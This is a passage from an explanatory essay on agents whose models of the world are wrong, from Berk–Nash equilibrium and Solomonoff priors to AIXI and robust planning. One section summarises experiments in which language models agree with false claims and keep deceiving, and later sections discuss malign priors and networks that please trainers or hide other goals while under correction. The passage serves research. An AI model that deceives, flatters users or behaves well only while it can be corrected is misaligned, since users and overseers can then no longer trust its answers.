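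This is consistent with the regression experiment. McLatchie and colleagues' proof assumes that the posterior has already concentrated around the best available hypothesis, and standard Bayes failed in the experiment because the posterior had not yet done so. But they also point out that changing the learning rate can't calibrate the best available hypothesis's predictions when that hypothesis is itself miscalibrated.

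Researchers have not agreed on how to choose the rate either. *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (2024) reviews several methods and calls the question a subject of ongoing research. One method requires refitting the model many times for each candidate rate, which would be slow for an agent that has to act.

### When the agent's actions determine what it sees

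The coin lands the same way whatever the agent believes. Many agents influence their own evidence, so which hypothesis fits best depends on how they behave. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe the stable outcomes of such learning. An agent is in a Berk–Nash equilibrium when:

- its behaviour is optimal given its beliefs;
- its beliefs include only the hypotheses that are closest, in KL divergence, to the data which that behaviour produces.

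In one of their examples, an instructor watches a student perform, gives praise or criticism, and then watches the student perform again. The two performances are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so feedback has no effect. The instructor believes that

next performance = last performance + effect of the feedback + noise.

This model leaves out regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually bad performance to be followed by a better one whatever the instructor says. If the instructor criticises every below-average performance and praises the rest, students improve by an average of 0.80 after criticism and get worse by 0.80 after praise. The instructor concludes that criticism works and begins to criticise some good performances too.

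Esponda and Pouzo assume that dishonest feedback damages the instructor's reputation, which limits how much the instructor criticises. If this damage is twice the performance's distance from average, the instructor ends up criticising every performance below 0.88, which is 81% of all performances. Criticised students then improve by 0.33 on average, and praised students get worse by 1.43. These results keep the instructor convinced that criticism works, so the instructor keeps criticising.

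Esponda and Pouzo prove that if an agent's behaviour settles, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) proves a similar result for a program that learns to defend a computer network. But behaviour may never settle. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a seller with a wrong model of demand chooses between two prices. Sales at either price make the other look more profitable, so the seller keeps switching.

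An agent can also get stuck on a suboptimal action when its model includes the truth. In an example from *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026), the average outcome of an action x is α + βx, and the agent's best action equals its estimate of β. Suppose the true values of α and β are both 10. An agent that believes α is 35 and β is 5 chooses x = 5 and expects an average outcome of 35 + 5 × 5 = 60. The true average is also 10 + 10 × 5 = 60. Because the agent correctly predicts the average outcome of the action it chose, it has no reason to try the better action, x = 10.

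AI agents that keep written notes can get stuck in a similar way. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) studied agents that record what they learn in text files. Some did worse after 30 hours of practice than at the start. One had written that it must build towers by throwing blocks instead of placing them. An agent that always throws blocks gets no evidence about placing them. After the researchers deleted the note, the agent built taller towers.

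### Wrong models that lead to the right decision

A false model does no harm if it is accurate about whatever the decision depends on. Esponda and Pouzo illustrate this with a worker who misunderstands a progressive tax. Suppose the tax on an income of x thousand dollars is x²/200 thousand dollars, and the effort of earning that income is as bad for the worker as losing another x²/200 thousand dollars. The worker's income varies slightly from year to year, so the worker can see roughly how the tax changes with income.

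| What the worker believes about the tax | Income chosen | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| The correct formula | 50 | 25 |
| A fixed amount plus a constant rate on each extra dollar | 50 | 25 |
| A constant share of all income | 67 | 22 |

The worker in the second row is wrong about the tax on most incomes, but at an income of 50 correctly learns that the tax on an extra dollar is 50 cents. The decision about how much to work depends only on that tax. The worker in the third row confuses the average rate with the rate on the next dollar, and so works too much.

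Linear regression has a similar property. Grünwald and van Ommen show that the closest linear model in KL divergence also has the smallest average squared error of any model considered, and correctly estimates that error. A designer who only needs predictions to be good on average can therefore use a linear model of a curved relationship, if there is enough data to find the best one.

An error may be harmless only while other beliefs are correct. *2-Step Agent* (2026) simulated a decision maker who learns from another program's predictions. The decision maker could still learn usefully when the program's regression was misspecified, but one inaccurate prior belief that had made no difference with a well-specified regression could then lead to harm.

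### Sycophancy and deception as equilibria

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply this theory to language models. They propose that sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), hallucination and deception can be the best responses given a false model of the world.

In their account of sycophancy, an agent either agrees with a user's mistake or corrects it, and then receives approval or not. Its model has a single parameter, θ. It assumes that agreeing wins approval with probability θ and correcting with probability 1 − θ, so it can't represent a user who usually likes both. If the true approval rates are p for agreeing and h for correcting, and the agent agrees a fraction s of the time, the closest value is

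θ = s × p + (1 − s) × (1 − h).

The agent prefers to agree when θ is above one half. Suppose that agreeing wins approval 60% of the time and correcting wins it 90% of the time. An agent that always agrees concludes that θ is 0.6. It wrongly infers that correcting would win approval only 40% of the time, so it keeps agreeing. An agent that always corrects concludes that θ is 0.1 and keeps correcting.

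| Approval for agreeing | Approval for correcting | Agent with one parameter | Agent that knows both rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | Corrects | Corrects |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | Agrees | Agrees |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | Can get stuck on either | Corrects |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | Switches back and forth | Corrects |

The last row has no stable action, so Xu and colleagues use a broader concept from Esponda and Pouzo's *Berk-Nash Rationalizability* (2025). A set of actions is self-justified if each action in it is optimal under some belief that best fits the data produced by actions in the set. The rationalizable actions are the largest such set. Esponda and Pouzo prove that this set contains every action that a learner takes infinitely often, including those in endless cycles. Xu and colleagues call a system safe only if the set contains no unsafe action. They use the same model to explain hallucination, with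 fluent falsehoods in place of agreement.

Their model of deception works more like the coin. An agent can report honestly for a reward of 10, or deceive for a reward of 100 if it succeeds and −100 if it is caught. Deception has a higher expected reward than honesty when the probability of getting caught is below 45%. Suppose the true probability is 80%, but the agent can only consider values from 0 to 10%. Getting caught repeatedly raises its estimate to at most 10%, so it still expects an average reward of 80 from deception but receives an average of −60.

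### What the language-model experiments tested

Xu and colleagues tested the theory on six models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Nano. In the sycophancy experiment, a user made a false claim, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose whether to agree with the claim or correct it. They told the model to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" and showed it the results of its last ten choices. They tried 100 combinations of approval rates, with ten runs of 50 steps for each.

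The results broadly matched the table. When only one response, correcting the user or agreeing, was well rewarded, the models mostly gave that response. When both approval rates were high, runs with the same rates ended differently. The models switched most often when both rates were low.

However, an agent without the supposed false model could produce the same pattern. It could estimate the two approval rates separately, expect about 50% from an action it hasn't tried recently, and always choose the action with the higher estimate. If it starts by agreeing and wins approval 60% of the time, it has little reason to try correcting. If both rates are low, its estimate for the action it is taking soon falls, and it returns to the other action once that action's earlier failures have dropped out of its ten-step memory. Xu and colleagues compared the models' behaviour with that of an agent that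 already knows both rates, but not with a learner of this kind. They also didn't ask the models to estimate the two rates. If the theory is right, those estimates should sum to about 1.

The deception experiment gives even weaker support. The researchers told an "overconfident" agent that the risk of getting caught was below 10% and that it rarely updates this belief, even after failures. It went on deceiving in nearly every round, even when it was certain to be caught. They told a "pessimistic" agent that the risk was above 90% and that safety was its highest priority, and it almost never deceived. These results show that the models followed their instructions, but not that training gives a language model a fixed range of possible beliefs. The pessimistic prompt also changed the agent's goals as well as its beliefs.

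Xu and colleagues conclude that safety depends on an agent's priors "rather than a continuous function of reward magnitude", and propose building agents that can't believe the risk of deception is low. But in their own model, the threshold for deception depends on the rewards:

(reward for success − reward for honesty) / (reward for success − reward if caught).

If the reward for successful deception is 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold rises from 45% to 90%. An agent that can't estimate the risk at below 50% would not deceive in the original game but would in this one. Designers would also need to find where a trained network represents this risk, a step the experiments did not include.

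The theory is also hard to test from behaviour alone. Molavi (2025) proves in *Misspecified Bayesianism* that if there are finitely many possible states and the prior gives each a nonzero probability, almost any sequence of beliefs is consistent with Bayesian updating under some false model. Xu and colleagues avoid part of this problem by specifying the false model in advance, but several other learning rules predict similar behaviour.

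### Checking a model against its own predictions

Bayes' rule compares an agent's hypotheses with one another, so it can favour one by 6,200 to 1 even when they all fit badly. A designer can test for this with a posterior predictive check, which involves drawing hypotheses from the agent's posterior, simulating new data from each, and checking whether the real data would be unusual among the simulations. For the coin, only about one simulation in 6,000 has 60 heads or fewer in 100 tosses, which strongly suggests that the model is missing something.

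Whether a check reveals that the model is wrong depends on what the designer chooses to compare with the model's predictions. Suppose another agent considers every possible bias, from 0 to 100% heads. In each round it predicts the next toss, winning 2 dollars if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. Its opponent secretly controls the coin and always makes the prediction fail. Heads and tails come up about equally often, so the agent becomes almost certain that the coin is fair and expects to gain 50 cents a round. Checking the number of heads would reveal no problem, but checking the agent's winnings would reveal one within about ten rounds, because with a fair coin the agent would lose ten times in a row only about once in a thousand attempts.

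Comparing students' improvement with their starting performance would also reveal the instructor's error. The instructor's model predicts the same average improvement for all criticised students, but those who start lowest improve the most.

Researchers are developing more automatic tests. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) checks whether the predictions of the ordinary posterior differ from those of an alternative one by more than they would if the model were correct. In simulated regression tasks, the test rejected misspecified models and accepted correct ones.

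A failed check doesn't show which hypothesis is missing. The designer may be able to add a hypothesis, start again with a much broader prior, or have the agent plan with a set of distributions instead of a single one. If the agent has misunderstood how people make choices, the designer may need to revise that part of the model as well.

Some false beliefs fit all the available data. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes an imaginary people who pray every morning and take the sunrise that follows as proof that their model of the world is correct. Their predictions are perfect, and they could discover the mistake only by skipping the prayer. Likewise, the agent that chose x = 5 could discover that its estimates are wrong only by choosing a different action.

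## Can an agent start with a prior that rules nothing out?

The statistician Dennis Lindley advised against assigning zero probability to anything logically possible, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who begged his opponents to consider that they might be mistaken. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists an AI's prior among the choices its designers must make, and warns that some mistakes in the prior could be permanent, because the AI would use the same faulty prior to judge any evidence of them.

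The rule is hard to follow when there are infinitely many hypotheses. They can't all have the same probability, because any equal share above zero would add up to more than 1. The probabilities have to shrink along the list, for example 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the designer needs a reason to put some hypotheses before others. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed listing every hypothesis that a computer program can express and favouring the shortest programs.

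### Solomonoff's universal prior

The Solomonoff prior gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, which is the chance of producing that program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The programs are written so that none is the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1. The prior probability of a sequence of observations x is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x:

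M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), over all programs p whose output begins with x.

Programs can also use random bits, so the prior covers hypotheses about chance. Suppose "always heads" takes 20 bits to write and "a fair coin" takes 15. The fair coin starts out 32 times as probable, but it gives each head a probability of one half, while "always heads" gives it a probability of one. After five heads the two hypotheses are equally probable, and after ten "always heads" is 32 times as probable.

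For any computable hypothesis μ, let K(μ) be the length of its shortest program, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Since M includes μ's contribution along with everyone else's,

M(x) ≥ 2^−K(μ) × μ(x).

This is the dominance inequality. Taking logarithms gives

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ).

The left side is the total log loss of an agent that predicts with M. It exceeds the total loss of an agent that knew μ from the start by at most K(μ) bits, however many observations there are. The previous section described a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and an agent that considers only 30% and 80%. After 1,000 tosses, that agent's total loss is typically about 150 bits higher than that of an agent that knew the truth. If "heads 60% of the time" takes 30 bits to write, the total loss of an agent with the Solomonoff prior is at most 30 bits higher.

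When the true process involves no chance, the number of mistakes is also limited. If the agent always predicts the next bit that has more weight behind it, each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 2^−K, the weight of the true program, so the agent makes at most K mistakes, or 1,000 if the true program has 1,000 bits.

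The log-loss bound holds even if the world is not computable. Demski and Garrabrant describe the hypotheses as experts whom the agent trusts to different degrees, and under the bound, the agent predicts almost as well as any computable expert. But they note that if no hypothesis is true, predicting well on average doesn't guarantee calibrated probabilities or accurate estimates of hidden quantities.

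### AIXI

Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's prior to an agent that acts, called AIXI. Each hypothesis is now a program q that takes in the agent's actions and produces its observations and rewards. AIXI discards the programs that don't match its experience so far. It then scores each plan, including plans that react to later observations, by

Σ 2^−ℓ(q) × (total reward that the plan earns in q),

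takes the first action of the best plan, and repeats the calculation after each observation.

In the tiger problem, AIXI would not need a designer to supply the listening accuracy. It would consider programs in which listening is 85% accurate, programs in which it is 65% accurate, and programs in which the tiger paces between the doors. It would then learn from experience which to believe.

AIXI comes to predict the results of its own behaviour almost perfectly. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, stress that this accuracy is limited to the actions AIXI takes, so it may remain wrong about the actions it avoids.

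### No computer can calculate it

Computing M(x) exactly requires knowing which programs eventually output x. Some programs run for a very long time before producing anything, and no general method can distinguish these from programs that never will. A computer can keep running more programs for longer, and its estimate of M(x) will rise towards the true value, but no general method can determine how close it is. AIXI is even harder to compute. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that no method of successive approximation converges on AIXI's choices, though one does exist for a version that accepts plans slightly worse than the best.

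A predictor that does well on every computable sequence must be uncomputable. Given any predictor that a computer can run, a slightly longer program can run the same predictor and output the opposite of each prediction. That program's output is a computable sequence, and the predictor gets every bit of it wrong.

Designers can restrict the prior to programs below a certain length and running time. In the discussion of Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), one commenter points out that similar error bounds then hold against any predictor within those limits. But a computer testing a billion billion programs per second would need about 80,000 years to test all of the roughly 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs of up to 100 bits. Another commenter objects that a time limit would usually exclude a full simulation of our own universe, so the restricted prior would leave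 out the truth.

### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and Solomonoff's theory leaves the choice of language open. The choice matters less for prediction as data accumulate. If a translator from one language to another takes 2,000 bits, switching languages adds at most 2,000 bits to any program, and so at most 2,000 to the limit on mistakes. That is small over an endless stream of observations, but a robot that makes only a few thousand observations may keep making the extra mistakes for as long as it runs.

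No such guarantee exists for AIXI, and Leike and Hutter show why with what they call a dogmatic prior. They start from any computable rule of behaviour, however foolish, and construct a prior that makes AIXI follow it:

1. Let ξ be the predictions of an ordinary universal prior, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
2. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent obeys the rule. The first time the agent disobeys, ν gives it a reward of 0 forever. Leike and Hutter call this hell.
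3. Combine the two into a new prior, ½ν + ½εξ, where ε is a small positive number. This prior still gives every computable environment a probability above zero.

One example is the rule "always listen" in the tiger problem. Rescaling the payoffs to run from 0 to 1 turns the −100 for opening the tiger's door into 0, the −1 for listening into 0.9, and the +10 for opening the safe door into 1. With ε = 0.05, the agent gives ν a probability of 1/1.05, or about 95%.

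| | If ν is right (95.2%) | If ξ is right (4.8%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep listening | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Open a door | 0 | At most 1 | At most 0.048 |

The agent listens forever. It never gets evidence against ν, because ν and ξ make identical predictions as long as it only listens. It would break the rule only if it came to expect almost no reward from obeying it. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to sets of environments that do not include the mixture ξ itself.

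Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. The prior is based on a programming language in which every program begins with m bits that scramble the agent's actions. All the scramblings are equally long, so the prior gives them equal weight. Their effects cancel out, and every action looks equally good to the agent.

These results undermine the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible. Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI scores highest by that measure only if the measure's prior is based on the same language as AIXI's own. If it is based on another language, AIXI's score can be close to the minimum.

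Leike and Hutter prove that giving every computable environment some probability isn't enough to make an agent explore. Nobody would choose a dogmatic prior on purpose, and they call the language behind the indifference prior unnatural because its shortest program has more than m bits. But to exclude bad priors, a designer would need a definition of which languages are natural, and Leike and Hutter know of no satisfactory one.

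An agent can instead explore more than AIXI does. With Thompson sampling, for instance, it picks one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. The dogmatic agent would pick a hypothesis from ξ about once in 21 draws, and would probably then open a door. The next reward above zero would prove ν false. A Thompson sampling agent eventually acts almost optimally in any computable environment, meaning that its expected shortfall from then on becomes negligible. But by then it may be able to achieve very little. For a robot at the top of a staircase, the hypothesis that one wrong step ends all future reward may be true.

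### A world that contains the agent

AIXI sits outside the world it models, whereas a real agent is part of its world and, as the first section explained, too small to store a complete model of it. Self-reference is another problem. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping an unfinished road whose builders will look at the map and deliberately build the road differently. No map can be accurate, whatever its size, because the road depends on the map. An agent whose predictions influence the world may have the same problem.

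An agent might be able to store the basic laws of its world in a short program and still not know what they imply, a problem researchers call logical uncertainty. Bayes' rule requires each hypothesis to assign a probability to every observation. If the agent can't work out that probability, it can't tell how much an observation should count for or against the hypothesis. Demski and Garrabrant explain that treating unproved mathematical statements as ordinary hypotheses and updating on each new proof makes beliefs oscillate instead of settling. A method called logical induction avoids some of these problems by requiring only that nobody can exploit the agent with bets that are quick to compute.

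All existing proofs that AIXI acts well, as opposed to predicting well, assume realizability. Without it, Berk's theorem guarantees at best that an agent will settle on the closest wrong hypothesis. Infra-Bayesianism is one attempt to do better, allowing hypotheses that describe part of the world and leave the rest open.

### Agents that predict each other

Self-reference becomes unavoidable when the world contains other agents of the same kind. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. If each player tries to simulate the other, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on, so neither calculation finishes.

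Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players of a repeated game learn to predict each other if each one's prior gives some probability to the other's actual strategy. They called this condition a grain of truth. Their play then approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could gain by changing strategy alone. The condition is hard to meet because the set of strategies the prior covers must also contain the best responses to beliefs about that set. The set of all computable strategies doesn't work, because the best response to a belief about all of them may not be computable.

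A prior over a small set of strategies can work. Suppose two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Each assumes that the other will cooperate until some particular round, or until it is cheated, and then cheat forever. The best response has the same form, such as cheating one round before the other probably will. But a player with this prior could not learn that an opponent forgives cheating.

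*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives a general solution using reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions such as "Does this program output heads with a probability above 0.5?" It answers yes if the probability is higher, no if it is lower, and may answer at random if it is exactly 0.5. The programs it is asked about can also consult it, even about themselves.

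A program could try to defeat the oracle by asking whether the program itself is more likely to output heads than tails, and then doing the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output tails, and the answer would be wrong. Always answering no fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs heads with probability exactly 0.5, and at that probability the oracle is allowed to answer at random. In the equilibrium of matching pennies, each player also shows heads half the time.

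Wyeth and colleagues prove that the set of strategies a program can carry out with the oracle's help includes every computable strategy, as well as an optimal strategy for every reasonable prior over the set. Bayesian players who know the rules of a repeated game therefore come close to a Nash equilibrium. Players who don't know the rules also come close if they use Thompson sampling. A 2016 version of the work claimed to solve the problem, but Wyeth and colleagues say it did not correctly state or prove the result for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting.

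The method also helps agents that predict themselves. Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI, predicts its own future actions instead of planning them, and it is guaranteed to learn well only if its own policy is among those it considers possible. Earlier work left open whether any set of policies meets this condition. Wyeth and colleagues construct one using reflective oracles. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* does so too, and adds a second method, the reflective universal inductor. However, Self-AIXI treats itself as separate from its environment.

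These proofs show that agents can hold consistent beliefs about one another, but the agents need unlimited computing power and must all consult the same oracle. A computer can approximate the oracle as closely as desired, but it can't calculate how close the approximation is at any point. The results don't explain how an agent should reason about a world too large for it to model.

### Could the prior contain agents of its own?

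In 2016, Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that a universal prior might be "malign". Its hypotheses include programs that simulate whole universes, and some of these universes may contain intelligent beings who might find it worthwhile to influence anyone who uses the prior.

Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, introduces the idea with an imaginary programming language in which the programmer has to type every letter ten times. Text inside quotation marks is exempt, and one command runs such text as ordinary code. The shortest way to write almost any long program is therefore to use that command and put an ordinary program in quotation marks. In the same way, the shortest program that predicts an agent's observations might work indirectly, by simulating someone else who predicts them. The argument then runs as follows:

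1. A universe with simple laws takes little space to describe. Xu estimates that 10 to 1,000 bytes could specify one in which intelligent life evolves. The estimate is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules.
2. The inhabitants work out that their universe is a short program, and that agents elsewhere may be using a universal prior to make important decisions.
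3. They find the parts of their universe that such a program might read as its output, and use them to send accurate predictions of what one of these agents will see.
4. The agent's observations confirm the predictions, so the hypothesis keeps its weight.
5. Just before an important decision, the inhabitants send a false prediction that leads the agent to do what they want.

The limit on total mistakes doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't restrict when they happen, and a single mistake at the right moment may be enough.

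For the plan to work, the indirect program has to be about as short as an honest one. An honest program has to describe the agent's universe and where the agent's sensors are in it. The inhabitants can save part of that description by ignoring places where nobody is making an important decision with a universal prior. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a suitable version of the prior, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on these would save about 30 to 40 bits. If that left the indirect program 10 bits shorter than the honest one, the agent would consider it about a thousand times as likely. Nobody can settle this by calculation, because finding the shortest program is uncomputable.

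### Replies to the argument

Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then betrays the agent need not be longer than one that only predicts correctly, because nobody has to write the betrayal into it. The betrayal would follow from the inhabitants' own reasoning, just as their cities and machines would.

Michael Cohen raised a different objection in a 2021 exchange with Christiano, *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. The inhabitants can't see which part of their universe the program reads as output. If they have to guess, they are no more likely to be right than the program is to read from that place anyway, so their intelligence doesn't help. Christiano replied that they could write the message in many places at once, including ones that a simple program would be likely to read. He added that an honest program has to pick out the data from one particular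 camera, which is also very unlikely. The two could not agree on whether a program was less likely to read the message or the camera data.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), objects that the inhabitants live in a computable universe, so they couldn't compute the prior they hope to influence. One reply is that they only need to predict more efficiently than the agent does, and algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency. This reply is stronger for an agent that uses a computable approximation than for one that somehow uses the exact prior.

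Wyeth used to reject the argument and now takes it more seriously. The Solomonoff prior doesn't assume that the agent is a machine inside the world. An agent using this prior would be surprised that its observations come from a robot's camera instead of, for example, the middle of a star. A universe whose inhabitants look specifically for decision-makers would explain this apparent coincidence. An agent that knew it was part of the world would not find it surprising.

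But Wyeth guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice. The other universe would need simple laws, intelligent life that evolves fairly early, and enormous computing power, and its inhabitants would have to care a lot about influencing other universes. The hypothesis also loses weight each time an important moment passes without interference.

### Learning a better prior

No one runs AIXI, but Christiano thinks ordinary neural networks have a related problem. *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains part of his reasoning. When people can't check the answer to a question, it may be easier for a network to learn which answer looks best to its trainers than which answer is true. The network might also learn to pursue some other goal and predict accurately only while its trainers can correct it. In both cases, its implicit prior favours a hypothesis that people would consider unlikely or unacceptable.

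In 2020, Christiano proposed giving the network a prior closer to a human one. Suppose that all the huskies in a set of training photographs are on snow, but the network will later have to recognise huskies on grass. A network might learn that any dog on a white background is a husky, which a person would find absurd. Under the proposal, people choose a set of written background notes, Z, to maximise

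log P(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z),

where x is a photograph and y is its correct label. People judge P(Z), the probability that the notes are true, before seeing the data. They also judge P(y | x, Z), how probable each label is if the notes are true. With 100 photographs, the calculation might look like this:

| Notes | Prior probability | Probability given to each correct label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
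| A husky is a dog on a white background | 0.001 | 0.99 | −6.9 − 1.0 = −7.9 |
| A husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog | 0.1 | 0.97 | −2.3 − 3.0 = −5.3 |

The second set of notes is chosen, although the first fits the photographs slightly better. People then use the chosen notes to label a random sample of the new photographs, and a network learns to imitate those labels. The network is trained on photographs like the ones it will see, so people decide how to generalise from snow to grass. Enough data could still outweigh the human prior. If the white-background rule kept its slight advantage in fit, it would overtake the better description after about 226 photographs.

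For harder tasks, the notes would have to contain everything useful that a network could learn from billions of examples. Christiano suggested that other AI systems could break such a huge text into pieces small enough for people to judge. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea, said in a 2021 podcast that they had nothing in mind "that actually seems like it would work", although she thought the direction was right.

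About a year after his proposal, Christiano wrote that Z would probably need to resemble the internal structure of the network it was meant to replace. In 2022, Geoffrey Irving similarly thought that Z would likely end up being a network's weights, the numbers it learns during training. People can't read billions of weights and judge how probable they are, so they would first need a way to translate what the network has learned into claims they can understand.

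## What can be done when no single probability is justified?

Designers sometimes know only that a probability lies within some range. Suppose they know that the tiger agent's microphone is between 70% and 85% accurate, but have no reason to favour any figure in between. Spreading probability evenly over accuracies would spread it unevenly over odds, so they would have to choose which one to treat evenly. They can avoid this choice by using a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that the agent uses together, without weighting any as more likely than the others. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) defines a credal set as closed and convex, so it contains its own boundary and every weighted average of its members. Such models have a long history, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014).

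### Choosing by the worst case

With a credal set, an action has a range of expected utilities, so the agent needs a new rule for choosing. Under maximin expected utility, it finds each action's lowest expected utility over the set, and takes the action for which this is highest:

choose the action A that maximises min EU(A), where the minimum is over all distributions in the set.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved in 1989 that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses in this way. One of the axioms, uncertainty aversion, is that a mixture of two equally good gambles is never worse than either of them.

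The table shows the expected payoff of opening the right-hand door when every sound so far has come from the left.

| Sounds from the left | If accuracy is 0.70 | If accuracy is 0.85 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −23.0 | −6.5 | −23.0 |
| 2 | −7.1 | +6.7 | −7.1 |
| 3 | +2.0 | +9.4 | +2.0 |

After two sounds, the agent listens once more instead of opening the door, and opens it only if the third sound also comes from the left. It does this because the plan's expected payoff is at least +0.26, including the penalty for listening, which is better than doing nothing. A Bayesian agent that spread its probability evenly over the range would open the door after two sounds, with an expected payoff of +1.2.

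In this example, the maximin agent behaves as if the accuracy were 0.70. Often, though, the worst case depends on the action. Suppose the probability that a lift is working lies between 0.3 and 0.7. One ticket pays 10 dollars if the lift works, another pays 10 dollars if it doesn't, and each costs 4 dollars. Each ticket has an expected payout of only 3 dollars in its own worst case, so a maximin agent would decline either ticket if offered it alone. An agent with a single probability would accept at least one of them, because one outcome must have a probability of at least one half.

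### Planning when the transitions are uncertain

A robust Markov decision process applies the maximin rule to an agent that acts repeatedly and can see the state of the world. The designer supplies a set of possible transition models, such as all those close to the frequencies in some data. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes the problem as a game in which the agent picks a plan and an imaginary opponent, called nature, picks the transition model that is worst for that plan. If the set has a 95% chance of containing the true model, the best plan has at least a 95% chance of performing at least as well as its calculated worst case.

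When nature can choose the probabilities separately for each state and action, the value v of a state s satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

v(s) = maxₐ minₚ Σ p(s′) × [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)]

Here p ranges over the possible transition probabilities for action a in state s, r is the immediate reward and γ is the discount factor. The ordinary Bellman equation is the same without the minimum. A planner can start from any guess for v and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each application multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

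Suppose a robot earns 10 for reaching a ward, with a discount factor of 0.9. A long corridor always takes two steps, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. In a short corridor, each attempt succeeds with a probability between 0.4 and 0.9, and a failed attempt returns the robot to the start. If the starting point is worth 9, the short corridor is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0.9 × 9 ≈ 8.9 in the worst case, so the robust planner chooses the long one. A planner that used the midpoint, 0.65, would value the short corridor at about 9.5 and choose it instead.

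Rectangularity is the assumption that the unknown probabilities can vary independently from state to state, and it can make a plan too pessimistic. Suppose a robot has to cross two ramps. On each ramp, wind pushes it left with probability p, which is between 0.2 and 0.8, and otherwise pushes it right. A push to the left knocks it off the first ramp, and a push to the right knocks it off the second. If p is the same on both ramps, the chance of crossing safely is (1 − p) × p, which is at least 0.16. A rectangular model also allows p to be 0.8 on the first ramp and 0.2 on the second, which lowers the worst case to 0.04.

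Without rectangularity, planning becomes hard because nature's choice in one state limits its choices in others, so the planner can't solve the problem state by state. Grand-Clément presents a proof that even calculating the worst case of a fixed plan can be NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. In the proof, a system moves between locations and earns a reward whenever it is at the first one. Nature chooses the probabilities of the moves, but the probabilities of entering each location must also sum to 1, which links the locations together. The worst case for the planner is the longest delay between returns to the first location, and the longest delay nature can guarantee comes from a tour that visits every location exactly once. Calculating the worst case would therefore show whether such a tour exists, which is a well-known hard problem.

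The best plan may also require the agent to remember what has happened. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions always leads to a reward and the other never does, and nature fixes which is which at the start. An agent that ignores the past can do no better than toss a coin each time, which is worth about 2.4 when γ is 0.9. If it remembers the result of its first attempt, it can get the reward every time after that, which is worth about 4.3.

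### When the agent cannot see the state

In a robust POMDP, the agent can't see the state, and the accuracy of its sensors may be uncertain too. The agent doesn't have a single belief state, because each model in the set gives a different one.

The result also depends on whether the unknown probabilities can change between steps. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) calls the uncertainty static if nature chooses them once and dynamic if it can choose again at every step. Suppose the tiger agent hears one sound from the left and then one from the right. If the accuracy is unknown but fixed, the sounds cancel and the belief returns to 0.5. If the accuracy can change between sounds, the first might have been 70% accurate and the second 85%, which gives a belief of 0.29 that the tiger is on the left. Swapping the accuracies gives 0.71, so the agent's belief ranges from 0.29 to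 0.71.

The designer also has to specify what nature can see and whether it moves before or after the agent. If nature can block a corridor after seeing which one the robot has chosen, choosing at random doesn't help the robot, but it may help if nature must move first. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) defines these rules by treating a robust POMDP as a game between two players with limited information. Two later papers build on this approach. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) covers total rewards, and *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2026) covers goals such as repeatedly returning to a charging station. Both assume rectangularity and let nature choose again at every step.

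### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

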